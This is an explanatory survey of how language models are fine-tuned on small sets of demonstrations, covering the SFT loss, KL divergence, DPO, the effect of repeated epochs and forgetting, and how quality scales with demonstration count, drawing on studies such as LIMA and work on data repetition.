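# Learning from limited demonstration data in language model alignment

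## Demonstrations, supervised fine-tuning and the basic formulas

A demonstration is a prompt paired with a response, written by a person or another model, that the model being trained should learn to give. Developers use demonstrations to turn a system that only continues text into one that answers questions, keeps to a format or writes in a particular voice. They usually do this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training that makes the demonstrated responses more probable. Good demonstrations take effort to write, so there are often few of them, and SFT on a small set tends to overfit or stop improving. Researchers have therefore proposed other training objectives for the same data, nearly all of which use a few basic formulas.

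### Where SFT stands in training

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that may be a whole word or part of one. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In pretraining, developers start from random weights and train the model to predict each next token in a very large body of documents. Meta's Llama 3, for example, was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens, with a vocabulary of 128,000 distinct tokens (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*). The pretrained model holds a great deal of knowledge, but predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Given a question, a pretrained model may continue with more questions,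 because many web pages do.

A demonstration shows which of the many plausible continuations the developer wants. Researchers dispute whether it can add much beyond that. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. If this is right, a rather small set of demonstrations should be enough. Their model gave good answers after training on 1,000 demonstrations. This is consistent with the hypothesis but does not settle it, because a larger set might have added more.

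SFT is usually the first step after pretraining. To produce the InstructGPT models, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had about 40 contractors write demonstrations, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrated responses. The contractors also ranked model outputs for 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a network that gives a response a numerical score. They then used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts to train the fine-tuned model to produce higher-scoring responses. Researchers call the last two steps reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Current pipelines also use rewards based on outcomes that a program can verify, such as the answer to a mathematics problem.

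This pipeline uses the demonstrations once, in the SFT loss. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, found this odd. Developers routinely build reward models from preference data but typically not from demonstrations, although demonstrations also carry information about what people want.

### The SFT loss, token by token

Write x for the prompt, y for a response made of the tokens y₁ to yₘ, and π_θ(y|x) for the probability that a model with weights θ gives to that response. The literature calls the model in this role a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The model produces one token at a time, so the probability of the whole response is a product:

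π_θ(y|x) = π_θ(y₁|x) × π_θ(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π_θ(yₘ|x, y₁…yₘ₋₁)

The SFT loss on one demonstration is the negative logarithm of this product, which turns it into a sum over tokens:

L_SFT(θ) = −log π_θ(y|x) = −Σⱼ log π_θ(yⱼ|x, y₁…yⱼ₋₁)

Training lowers the average of this quantity over all demonstrations.

Suppose a demonstrated response has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, each conditioned on the demonstration's earlier tokens. The response has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the loss is −ln 0.08 = 2.53. The second token contributes 1.61, almost two thirds of the loss. If training raises its probability from 0.2 to 0.4 and the others stay the same, the probability of the response doubles to 0.16 and the loss falls to 1.83. The loss reaches zero only when every demonstrated token has probability 1, and it doesn't depend on how good any other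 response would have been.

SFT is a form of behaviour cloning, which imitates an expert through supervised learning on the expert's actions. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Sun (2024) treats the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and the text with that token appended as the new state. This environment is deterministic and known, so text generation is, as Zeng and colleagues note, a simpler setting than those in which researchers usually analyse behaviour cloning. Early errors can still compound, because the model continues from the expert's tokens during training but from its own in use.

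### SFT as minimising a divergence

There is a second way to write the same objective, and several of the alternatives to SFT start from it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution, Q, is from another, P:

D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ_y P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Let π_E(y|x) be the probability that the expert would give response y. Splitting the logarithm gives

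D_KL(π_E‖π_θ) = Σ_y π_E(y|x) log π_E(y|x) − Σ_y π_E(y|x) log π_θ(y|x)

The first sum depends only on the expert, so training cannot change it. The second, with its minus sign, is the SFT loss averaged over the expert's responses. The weights that minimise the SFT loss therefore also minimise the KL divergence from the expert to the model. Sun shows that the result is the same whether one compares distributions over single tokens or complete responses.

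The equivalence holds for the expert's full distribution, but a dataset is only a sample from it, often with a single response per prompt. Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy case of one prompt and three possible responses. The starting model gives each response a probability of 1/3, and the dataset contains only the third response. The exact SFT solution puts probability 1 on that response and 0 on the other two, even if the expert would have been willing to give them.

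The order of the two distributions matters. SFT puts the expert first, which is usually called the forward KL. The expert's probabilities then weight the sum, and the divergence grows without limit if the model's probability for any of the expert's responses approaches zero. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this effect as mass-covering, meaning that the model has to keep some probability on everything in the data. The reverse KL, D_KL(π_θ‖π_E), uses the model's probabilities as weights. It is large when the model produces responses that the expert would not give, but it does not directly penalise the model for leaving out some of the expert's responses. Minimising it tends to concentrate the model on some of the expert's responses, which the literature calls mode-seeking.

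Suppose the expert answers briefly 70% of the time and at length 30% of the time, and the model can reproduce only one kind of answer. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves that the reverse KL of matching a single component exactly is minus the logarithm of that component's share. That is 0.36 for the brief answers and 1.20 for the long ones, so minimizing the reverse KL selects the brief answers. The forward KL is infinite for either choice. A large language model can represent both kinds, so there the result describes at most a tendency. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) finds in its analysis that the mode-seeking bias disappears when the target distribution is very flat, though its experiments with language models showed no such reversal on average.

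Neither order is better in general. Sun considers mass-covering objectives more suitable for close-ended tasks, while Zeng and colleagues see a case for mode-seeking objectives when the model should imitate only some aspects of the demonstrations. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) directly compares the two orders on a 3-billion-parameter model trained to match a teacher's token probabilities. On recent news facts that the model had not known before, it reached 38.00% accuracy with the forward KL and 11.00% with the reverse KL. On a tool-use task, the figures were 66.30% and 55.67%. The comparison covers only one small model, and the reverse KL may have been at a disadvantage because all other settings were kept from the main experiments, which used the forward KL.

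The reverse KL is also harder to use in practice than the forward KL, which requires only the expert's responses. It requires responses sampled from the model in training and the expert's probability for each of them, which is unknown. Sun's remedy is to train a discriminator, a classifier that tells demonstrations from the model's own responses, and to derive the missing quantity from its output.

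### Preference pairs and the reward objective

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which, y⁺, a judge prefers to the other, y⁻. Such judgements are often easier to collect than demonstrations, because choosing between two answers takes less work than writing one. To turn them into a reward, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which every response has a score r(x, y) and the probability of preferring one response depends on the difference in scores:

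P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 1 gives 0.73. Developers fit the reward model by minimising −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the pairs. This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change it. Sun argues that real preference data can be very noisy and may rarely satisfy the assumption.

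With a reward in hand, the next step is to find a policy that scores well without straying too far from a reference model, a fixed copy that is normally the model as SFT left it. The standard objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β D_KL(π_θ‖π_ref)

where the expectation runs over responses sampled from π_θ, and β sets the price of departing from the reference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The policy stands first in this divergence, so responses that the reference would almost never give are costly.

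The objective has an exact solution. Define

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this definition for r and substituting the result into the objective gives, for each prompt, β log Z(x) − β D_KL(π_θ‖π_opt). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is at its best, zero, when the policy equals π_opt. In words, the best policy takes the reference probability of each response, multiplies it by exp(reward/β) and normalises.

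If the demonstrated response in Li and colleagues' toy case has a reward of R and the other two have a reward of zero, the solution assigns the demonstrated response a probability of e^(R/β) / (2 + e^(R/β)). This is 58% when R equals β and 99% when R is five times β. Unlike under SFT, the other responses keep some probability, but this depends on the reward being capped. If a method can choose any reward that makes the demonstration more probable, it can raise R indefinitely, and the result approaches the SFT solution.

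Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real model, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 2 × 10¹⁵ responses of only three tokens. Developers therefore approximate the solution with reinforcement learning, sampling responses and adjusting the model's weights according to the reward each response receives.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a way round both the sampling and the separate reward model. Rearranging the solution expresses the reward through the policy:

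r(x, y) = β log [π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference Z(x) cancels. Putting the policy in training, π_θ, in the place of π_opt gives the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

L_DPO(θ) = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log [π_θ(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

averaged over the pairs. The quantity β log [π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] is the implicit reward, a score read off from the probabilities of two models. At the start of training the policy usually equals the reference, both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of y⁺ while halving that of y⁻, the loss falls to 0.63. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, with more weight on pairs that the implicit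 reward still ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

DPO requires both a preferred and a rejected response, but a demonstration provides only the preferred one. Several methods sample the rejected response from the model itself, assuming that the demonstration is better.

### How few demonstrations count as limited

Studies of limited demonstration data use anywhere from seven demonstrations per model to 50,000. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, trained a separate model for each of 20 authors on seven of that author's texts. They regarded even a thousand examples as far too much to ask of one person. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, compared sets of 500 and 4,000 demonstrations, divided equally between answers for adults and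 answers for children. Zhou and colleagues used 1,000 demonstrations, about 750,000 tokens, for a general-purpose assistant. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) used sets of 14,000, 26,000 and 50,000, the largest of which exceeds the demonstration set behind InstructGPT.

These counts are hard to compare directly because the starting models and the tasks differ. Zhou and colleagues started with a model that had only been pretrained, so their 1,000 demonstrations had to teach it to act as an assistant at all. Shaikh and colleagues and Wiliński and colleagues started with models that already followed instructions, and the self-play experiments started with one that had already been through SFT on the UltraChat200k dataset. Seven texts may partly teach a model one author's style, but nobody would expect them to produce a general assistant.

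## How supervised fine-tuning on few demonstrations overfits and stalls

Developers often make several passes, or epochs, over their demonstrations, and published recipes differ widely in how many. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) list two epochs over more than two million demonstrations for Olmo 3, and 15 epochs over a curated set of reasoning problems for LIMO. They add that developers typically report the number without testing others. The choice matters because training loss tends to keep falling with each epoch, whether or not the model's responses are still improving.

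### What repeated epochs do to the probabilities

At each position in a response, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. If p_k is the probability of token k, the derivative of the SFT loss with respect to that token's score is

p_k − 1 for the demonstrated token, and p_k for every other token

Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its derivative, so it raises the demonstrated token's score in proportion to 1 − p_k and lowers each other token's score in proportion to that token's current probability.

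Suppose a demonstrator would open an answer with "Yes" 50% of the time, "Indeed" 30% and "Certainly" 20%, but the training set contains only one answer to this prompt, which happens to open with "Certainly". A model that starts with these same frequencies already matches the demonstrator. The first update still pushes "Certainly" up with a strength of 0.8 and pushes the other two down, "Indeed" by 0.3 and "Yes", the most common opening, by 0.5. The upward push on "Certainly" weakens as its probability grows, falling to 0.01 when the probability reaches 99%, but it never reaches zero.

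In a large dataset, answers to similar prompts open in different ways, such as with "Yes" or "Indeed", and their gradient updates balance near the demonstrator's true frequencies. A small dataset has few such answers, and even those may not balance each other, because a large network can tell a few hundred prompts apart and fit each response separately. Repeated epochs then move the model towards the exact minimum of the loss, where all the probability is on the one demonstrated response to each prompt.

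Kopiczko and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on sets of 200 to 51,200 demonstrations and recorded how often the model's most probable next token matched the training text. For Olmo3-7B, the match rate rose from 75.7% after one epoch to 98.0% after 16 and 100.0% after 32. The rate depended mainly on the number of epochs and hardly at all on the size of the set. With more epochs, the entropy of the model's predictions (its uncertainty about the next token) also fell on held-out demonstrations.

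Lower entropy means less variety when a user samples several responses. This may be harmless on a task with one right answer, but a user who asks for several different ideas may get variations of the same one.

### Errors that build up in the model's own text

In use, the model continues from its own tokens rather than the demonstrator's. Once it has written something the demonstrator never would have, it is continuing a kind of text that the demonstrations don't cover, so it is more likely to make further mistakes.

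As a rough illustration, suppose each token has a 0.1% chance of being such a slip and, in the worst case, every token from the slip onwards is bad. A 100-token response then contains about 5 bad tokens on average, and a 1,000-token response about 370. If each slip spoiled only one token, the averages would be 0.1 and 1. A small demonstration set should make the problem worse because it covers fewer situations.

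Language models probably do much better than this worst case, because their pretraining data contains plenty of text with mistakes, including some where the writer recovers from them. *Self-Rewarding PPO* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) lists compounding errors as one reason behaviour cloning is unreliable, but its experiments do not separate this effect from other causes of poor results. Methods that train on the model's own samples remove the mismatch, which is part of their appeal.

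### Three meanings of overfitting

Researchers use "overfitting" for at least three different changes: a rise in validation loss (the SFT loss on held-out demonstrations), worse responses to new prompts, and the loss of abilities the model had before fine-tuning, which researchers also call forgetting. One often occurs without the others, so it is not a reliable sign of them.

The demonstrator with three openings shows how validation loss can rise without the responses getting worse. A model that matches the demonstrator's frequencies has an expected loss of 1.03 on the first token. If the model becomes overconfident and gives "Yes" a probability of 98% and the other two openings 1% each, its expected loss rises to 2.31, even though the demonstrator would have used every opening it produces. The loss is high whenever the model is confident in one good answer and the held-out demonstration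 contains a different one.

Validation loss also uses only the demonstrator's text, so it gives no direct evidence of what happens when the model writes alone.

When Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B for more epochs, its accuracy on reasoning benchmarks improved even though its loss on 1,000 held-out demonstrations rose substantially. Stopping at the lowest validation loss would have forfeited much of the accuracy gain. They recommend stopping instead when the model's match with the training text approaches 100%.

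### Extra epochs on general instruction data

On broad mixtures of instructions and conversations, extra epochs have helped little and sometimes done clear harm. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* reports an SFT baseline in which Mistral-7B, a 2023 model, was trained for three epochs on UltraChat200k. The second and third epochs improved its average over six benchmarks by no more than 1%. In another run, a version of Mistral-7B already fine-tuned on the same data was trained for one more epoch, and its average fell from 58.14 to 57.23. Two of the six scores rose, but there were larger losses on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge (60.92 to 57.89), and ARC, a set of science questions (60.41 to 57.76).

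This plateau is weak evidence about small demonstration sets, because UltraChat200k contains about 200,000 dialogues and a model may have little left to learn from them after one pass. The benchmarks also mostly test knowledge and reasoning, often through multiple choice, so they could easily miss an improvement in conversational answers.

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger decline, again on a large dataset. Their "extended" SFT ran for six epochs instead of two on TULU-v2-mix, which has 326,000 examples from 11 sources. They tested Mistral-7B on GSM8k (mathematical word problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions), IFEval (following instructions, as checked by a program) and AlpacaEval (conversational answers, which an automated judge compares with another model's).

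| Score of Mistral-7B (%) | Pretrained | SFT, 2 epochs | SFT, 6 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | 37.30 | 46.47 | 29.04 |
| GPQA, with written reasoning | 12.50 | 23.88 | 16.74 |
| GPQA, direct answer | 27.23 | 26.34 | 29.46 |
| IFEval, loose scoring | 30.58 | 42.45 | 39.21 |
| AlpacaEval, win rate adjusted for length | 0.07 | 8.95 | 9.75 |
| Average over the four benchmarks | 21.81 | 29.96 | 24.22 |

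GSM8k accounts for about three quarters of the fall in the average. After six epochs, the model was worse at these math problems than before fine-tuning, but its conversational answers were slightly better than after two epochs. With Llama3-8B, longer training raised the IFEval score from 28.42% to 34.77% and again lowered the math score.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model overfitted to the domains of the training data, which may be right. But for Mistral-7B, GPQA accuracy fell when the model had to write out its reasoning and rose when it answered directly. The model may instead have kept its knowledge and become worse at producing a chain of reasoning, or at giving the final answer in the form the scoring program requires.

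The same paper also reports an experiment with fewer demonstrations. After the two epochs on TULU-v2-mix, the researchers trained Mistral-7B further on 9,000 demonstrations written by GPT-4, for ten epochs according to their list of settings. The AlpacaEval win rate rose from 8.95% to 22.63%, while the GSM8k score fell from 46.47% to 35.18%. They attribute the drop to the lack of mathematics in the small set. But when they added 40,000 examples from the original mixture, the GSM8k score fell further, to 27.52%. This suggests that missing mathematics doesn't fully explain the drop, and that the additional training itself may have contributed.

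### When many epochs on a small set work better

Kopiczko and colleagues obtained nearly the opposite result on chain-of-thought demonstrations, in which a long chain of written reasoning precedes the answer. A stronger model had written the responses, which covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and conversation. Each run started from a pretrained model and made up to 51,200 updates, with one demonstration per update. This allowed one epoch over 51,200 demonstrations or, for example, 128 epochs over 400. The researchers chose the learning rate that worked best for the single epoch, so the settings did not favour repetition.

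They then measured accuracy on GPQA and on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics competition:

| Epochs | Demonstrations | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Repetition helped all three models up to a point. Olmo3-7B then stayed level, while the two Qwen models declined, the smaller one steeply. The table cannot show whether too many epochs or too few demonstrations caused the decline, because both change from row to row.

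A further experiment gives a cleaner comparison by keeping the demonstration set fixed as the number of epochs increases. Olmo3-7B learned from mathematics solutions written by Qwen3-8B. With 1,600 demonstrations, its average accuracy rose from 22.1% after 4 epochs to 35.5% after 16. With 800, it rose from 25.4% after 8 epochs to 30.1% after 32. Extra passes over the same few demonstrations therefore helped, at least within this range.

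Much of the gain from repetition seems to come from the model learning to finish its responses. After one epoch on 51,200 demonstrations, Olmo3-7B finished only 31% of its responses on GPQA, and the rest hit the 30,000-token limit without an answer. After 16 epochs on 3,200 demonstrations, it finished 99%, and its overall accuracy was 40% rather than 13%. Among finished responses, however, accuracy was 43% after one epoch and 41% after 16. These figures don't show that repetition made the model much better at science, although the questions the one-epoch model finished may have been easier, so its reasoning could still have been worse.

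Models may need so many passes to learn to end their responses because only one token in a response of several thousand marks the end. That token contributes just one term to the summed loss, and each pass gives the model one chance per demonstration to learn when to produce it.

Olmo3-7B did about as well when trained only on solutions with wrong final answers as when trained on correct ones, which suggests that it was mostly learning how to conduct and conclude a long argument. After 16 epochs, it scored 40.0% with wrong solutions and 37.3% with correct ones on AIME 2024, and 33.3% and 34.2% respectively on AIME 2025. The researchers suggest that the wrong solutions may come from harder problems and be useful for that reason. They also propose that repetition brings out abilities the model acquired in pretraining, which resembles the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, but they regard the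 cause of the effect as unexplained.

Qwen3-8B's attempts may also have become more alike between 16 and 32 epochs. Its average accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, but the share of problems it solved in at least one of several attempts fell from 70.9% to 61.6%. Olmo3-7B did not show this pattern, and the smaller set may again have contributed.

Differences in training and testing may explain why these findings differ from the decline that Zhang and colleagues observed. The number of epochs is a poor measure of how much training a model has received. Six epochs over 326,000 examples amount to almost two million demonstration presentations, about 38 times the largest budget in the repetition experiments. The reasoning demonstrations included mathematics, so AIME tested something close to the training data, whereas GSM8k lay outside most of what the instruction mixture covered. The models in the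 repetition experiments also did not usually finish long chains of reasoning before fine-tuning, so they had an obvious skill to learn.

Neither result settles how many epochs to use with a few hundred conversational demonstrations. Kopiczko and colleagues tested only problems with a definite answer, where a loss of variety does little harm. Their smallest datasets may also contain a lot of text, because responses could be up to 10,000 tokens long, more than ten times the average length in LIMA.

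### Does SFT memorise?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), a well-known comparison, is more critical of SFT. It took a checkpoint of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B that had been through some SFT and continued training with either more SFT or reinforcement learning (RL), using equal computation. In one task, a card game, the model had to combine four card values into an expression equal to 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model had to navigate a city from written directions, answering with compass directions in training and with "left" or "right" in the test. The prompt stated the rule that applied.

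In the text version of the card game, further SFT lowered success under the new rule from 11.5% to 3.4%, while RL raised it to 15.0%. In navigation, SFT lowered the share of correct steps from 80.8% to 1.3%, while RL raised it to 91.8%. The pattern was the same in versions of both tasks with images. SFT also did worse than RL when the rules stayed the same but the cards changed colour or the routes were in other cities.

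"Memorises" is not quite the right word for this. Chu and colleagues define memorisation as the ability to produce near-exact copies of training examples, but the rule tests measured whether the model would follow a rule that differed from the one in training. Kopiczko and colleagues trained models that fitted their training responses almost perfectly and still solved new problems, so memorising demonstrations does not rule out generalising from them.

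The navigation result looks more like forgetting. The starting checkpoint already handled "left" and "right" correctly four times out of five, and further SFT removed that ability. Every demonstration used compass directions, so the loss never penalised the model for ignoring the prompt's direction terms. But RL also trained only on compass directions and preserved the ability, so narrow data cannot be the only cause.

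The comparison has some limits as evidence against SFT. The RL procedure let the model revise its answer after feedback from a verifier, a program that checks the result. With ten rounds of verification, RL improved performance on the new card rule by 5.99 points, but with one round it improved performance by only 0.48. In this setting, RL also needed a moderate amount of SFT first. All runs that started directly from the pretrained model failed because it produced long, unstructured text from which the researchers could not extract an answer. When RL started from a checkpoint with too much SFT, it could not restore performance under the new rule.

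*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that RL generalises better than SFT in vision-language models, and proposes to narrow the gap by filtering the demonstrations. It also cites work in which fairly small models reason better after SFT on another model's responses than after RL. If so, the choice of demonstrations may matter as much as the choice between SFT and RL.

### Why SFT forgets

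Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offer an explanation that would apply to the navigation result. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, with the same prompts for SFT and RL. The RL reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, with no penalty for departing from the starting model. Because a model trained with gentler settings may forget less merely because it learns less, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared them at equal performance on the new task. RL left scores on unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged. SFT reached the same performance only with substantial losses on those benchmarks, and in mathematics even small gains came with large losses.

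Of the quantities tested, the best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting model and the fine-tuned model on prompts from the new task. In a small image-recognition experiment, a curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how far the weights had moved. In the language-model experiments, it explained 71%.

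The small experiment also shows where the divergence comes from. A network had to decide whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and any digit with the right parity counted as correct. Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, the starting network assigns a probability of 60% to "4", 19% to "2", 1% to "8" and 20% to "7". The nearest fully correct solution drops "7" and scales up the others proportionally, to 75%, 23.75% and 1.25%. Its KL divergence from the starting distribution, with the new distribution first, is 0.22. Always answering "8" is just as accurate but has a divergence of 4.61.

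RL tends to find a solution close to the starting model because it trains on on-policy samples, which are responses the model generates during training. A response the model almost never produces hardly ever receives a reward. SFT trains the model to match the supplied labels, so if the labeler always wrote "8", the network has to change as much as necessary to output "8".

To test this account, Shenfeld and colleagues computed the labels for the nearest correct solution and used them for SFT. The network then forgot less than with RL. They also tested whether RL's advantage might come from negative examples, since RL lowers the probability of wrong responses and SFT does not. On the science questions, they sampled responses from the model and trained it only on the correct ones. This method behaved like RL despite using no negative examples. A method that used negative examples from another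 model behaved like SFT.

On this account, SFT causes forgetting because demonstrations can differ greatly from anything the model would have written, not because of the loss itself. A developer could therefore reduce forgetting by choosing, among equally good responses, those to which the model already assigns fairly high probability. This doesn't help when the demonstrations are meant to teach an unfamiliar style, because they then need to differ from what the model would write. The evidence comes from models of moderate size, and Shenfeld and colleagues do not know why a large shift on one task disturbs others.

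Repeating a small set of demonstrations does not necessarily make forgetting worse. Kopiczko and colleagues compared many epochs over 200 demonstrations with one epoch over larger sets, using the same number of updates. Both lowered Olmo3-7B's MMLU score, but repetition lowered it less. One possible reason, based on the derivative of the loss, is that updates on repeated demonstrations become very small once the model gives their tokens probabilities close to 1, whereas new demonstrations keep changing the model in new directions. Nobody has yet checked whether the repeated runs also had a smaller KL divergence on the training task, as Shenfeld and colleagues' account would predict.

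## How quality grows with the number of demonstrations

Good demonstrations are expensive, so a developer who has a thousand wants to know how much another thousand would improve the model. Results from ordinary SFT appear contradictory. In some experiments, a thousand demonstrations worked about as well as many times that number, while in others accuracy was still rising when the researchers ran out of data. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers measured.

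### LIMA and the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis

The case for small demonstration sets rests largely on LIMA, a model that Zhou and colleagues built in 2023 by fine-tuning LLaMA 65B on 1,000 demonstrations. They took 750 from online forums and how-to guides and 50 from a collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. From Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, they accepted only the top answer to a question, and only if it had a user score of at least 10. They also dropped answers that were very short, very long or in the first person. The resulting set had varied prompts and responses in a fairly uniform style.

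Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA at least as good as GPT-4 in 43% of cases and at least as good as DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. LIMA also tended to beat the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on Alpaca, an automatically generated dataset of 52,000 demonstrations. Because the two training sets differ in quality as well as size, this result shows only that training on 1,000 good demonstrations can work better than training on many more poor ones.

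Zhou and colleagues explained these results with the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model gains almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning only selects a "subdistribution of formats". A pretrained model can produce forum arguments, encyclopedia entries and helpful answers, and on this view fine-tuning mostly trains it to produce the helpful answers.

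Some smaller experiments fit the hypothesis well. The 1,000 demonstrations were all single-turn, and LIMA lost track of the conversation in 6 of 10 multi-turn tests. Adding 30 dialogues to the training data raised the share of excellent turns from 45.2% to 76.1% and cut failures from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Thirty dialogues seem too few to teach a model how conversation works, so LIMA had presumably learned this in pretraining.

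LIMA was less reliable at refusing harmful requests. Its training set included 13 demonstrations that partly or fully declined such a request, and it responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. A few demonstrations can apparently teach a model to refuse sometimes, but not to judge very well when it should.

### What the LIMA plateau measured

To test the effect of quantity, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller LLaMA 7B on increasingly large samples of filtered Stack Exchange answers. ChatGPT graded the models' responses for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 6. The grades did not improve even when the training set grew 16-fold.

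Changing the kind of data had more effect. A model trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers scored about 0.5 points higher than one trained on 2,000 unfiltered answers. It also outscored a model trained on 2,000 wikiHow articles, which are well written but all answer "how to" questions. Zhou and colleagues attribute this second gap to the diversity of the prompts, but note that the two sources may differ in other ways. Length is one difference, since the wikiHow responses in LIMA's own training set were more than three times as long as those from Stack Exchange.

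The grading scale limits what we can conclude from the plateau, because the descriptions of its six levels don't mention whether an answer is correct. The top two levels differ mainly in organisation, with the highest grade going to responses that use devices such as headings, bullet points or numbered lists. A model that already writes clear, complete-looking answers may therefore have little left to gain on this scale, even if more data would make it right more often.

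### Accuracy on a specific task

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, measured correctness instead. They fine-tuned pretrained Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on sets of 100 to 10,000 demonstrations, or as many as each dataset contained. The tasks were mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-hop questions, which require the model to combine several facts. In every case, they found that accuracy P grew with the number of demonstrations D roughly as a power law:

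P = a × D^(1/b)

For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, the set of mathematical word problems, the fitted values are a = 19.47 and b = 7.66. Doubling D multiplies P by 2^(1/7.66), or about 1.095, wherever one starts. The curve gives

- 48.0% with 1,000 demonstrations
- 52.5% with 2,000
- 57.5% with 4,000
- 62.9% with 8,000, slightly more than the 7,500 available

Each doubling adds about five points but requires twice as many new demonstrations as the one before. The gain per hundred added demonstrations therefore falls from 0.45 points in the first doubling to 0.25 in the second and 0.14 in the third. The formula cannot hold indefinitely, since it passes 100% at about 280,000 demonstrations.

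The same calculation for the other tasks shows how much the value of more data varies:

| Llama-3-8B, from the fitted curves | Score with 1,000 | Score with 2,000 | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 48.0% | 52.5% | 9.5% |
| Multi-hop questions | 28.1% | 30.7% | 9.3% |
| Instruction following, Conifer data | 55.5% | 58.8% | 6.0% |
| Instruction following, Dolly data | 42.9% | 44.3% | 3.3% |
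| Coding | 36.4% | 37.5% | 3.0% |

For coding, doubling the number of demonstrations adds about one point, which many developers would call a plateau. The two rows on instruction following use the same benchmark with different demonstrations. Conifer's prompts contain explicit constraints, like those in the benchmark, whereas Dolly's are ordinary questions such as how to start running. According to the fitted curves, all 15,000 Dolly demonstrations would bring the model to 48.8%, well below what 1,000 Conifer demonstrations achieve.

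These curves probably overstate the value of new demonstrations somewhat, because models given larger sets also received more training updates. Every run lasted three epochs, and the batch size grew more slowly than the dataset, so the 8-billion-parameter model received 150 updates with 100 demonstrations, 375 with 1,000, and about 1,400 with 7,500. Kopiczko and colleagues found that extra epochs over a fixed set of reasoning demonstrations can raise accuracy considerably, so a model might have done better with 100 demonstrations if it had seen them more often.

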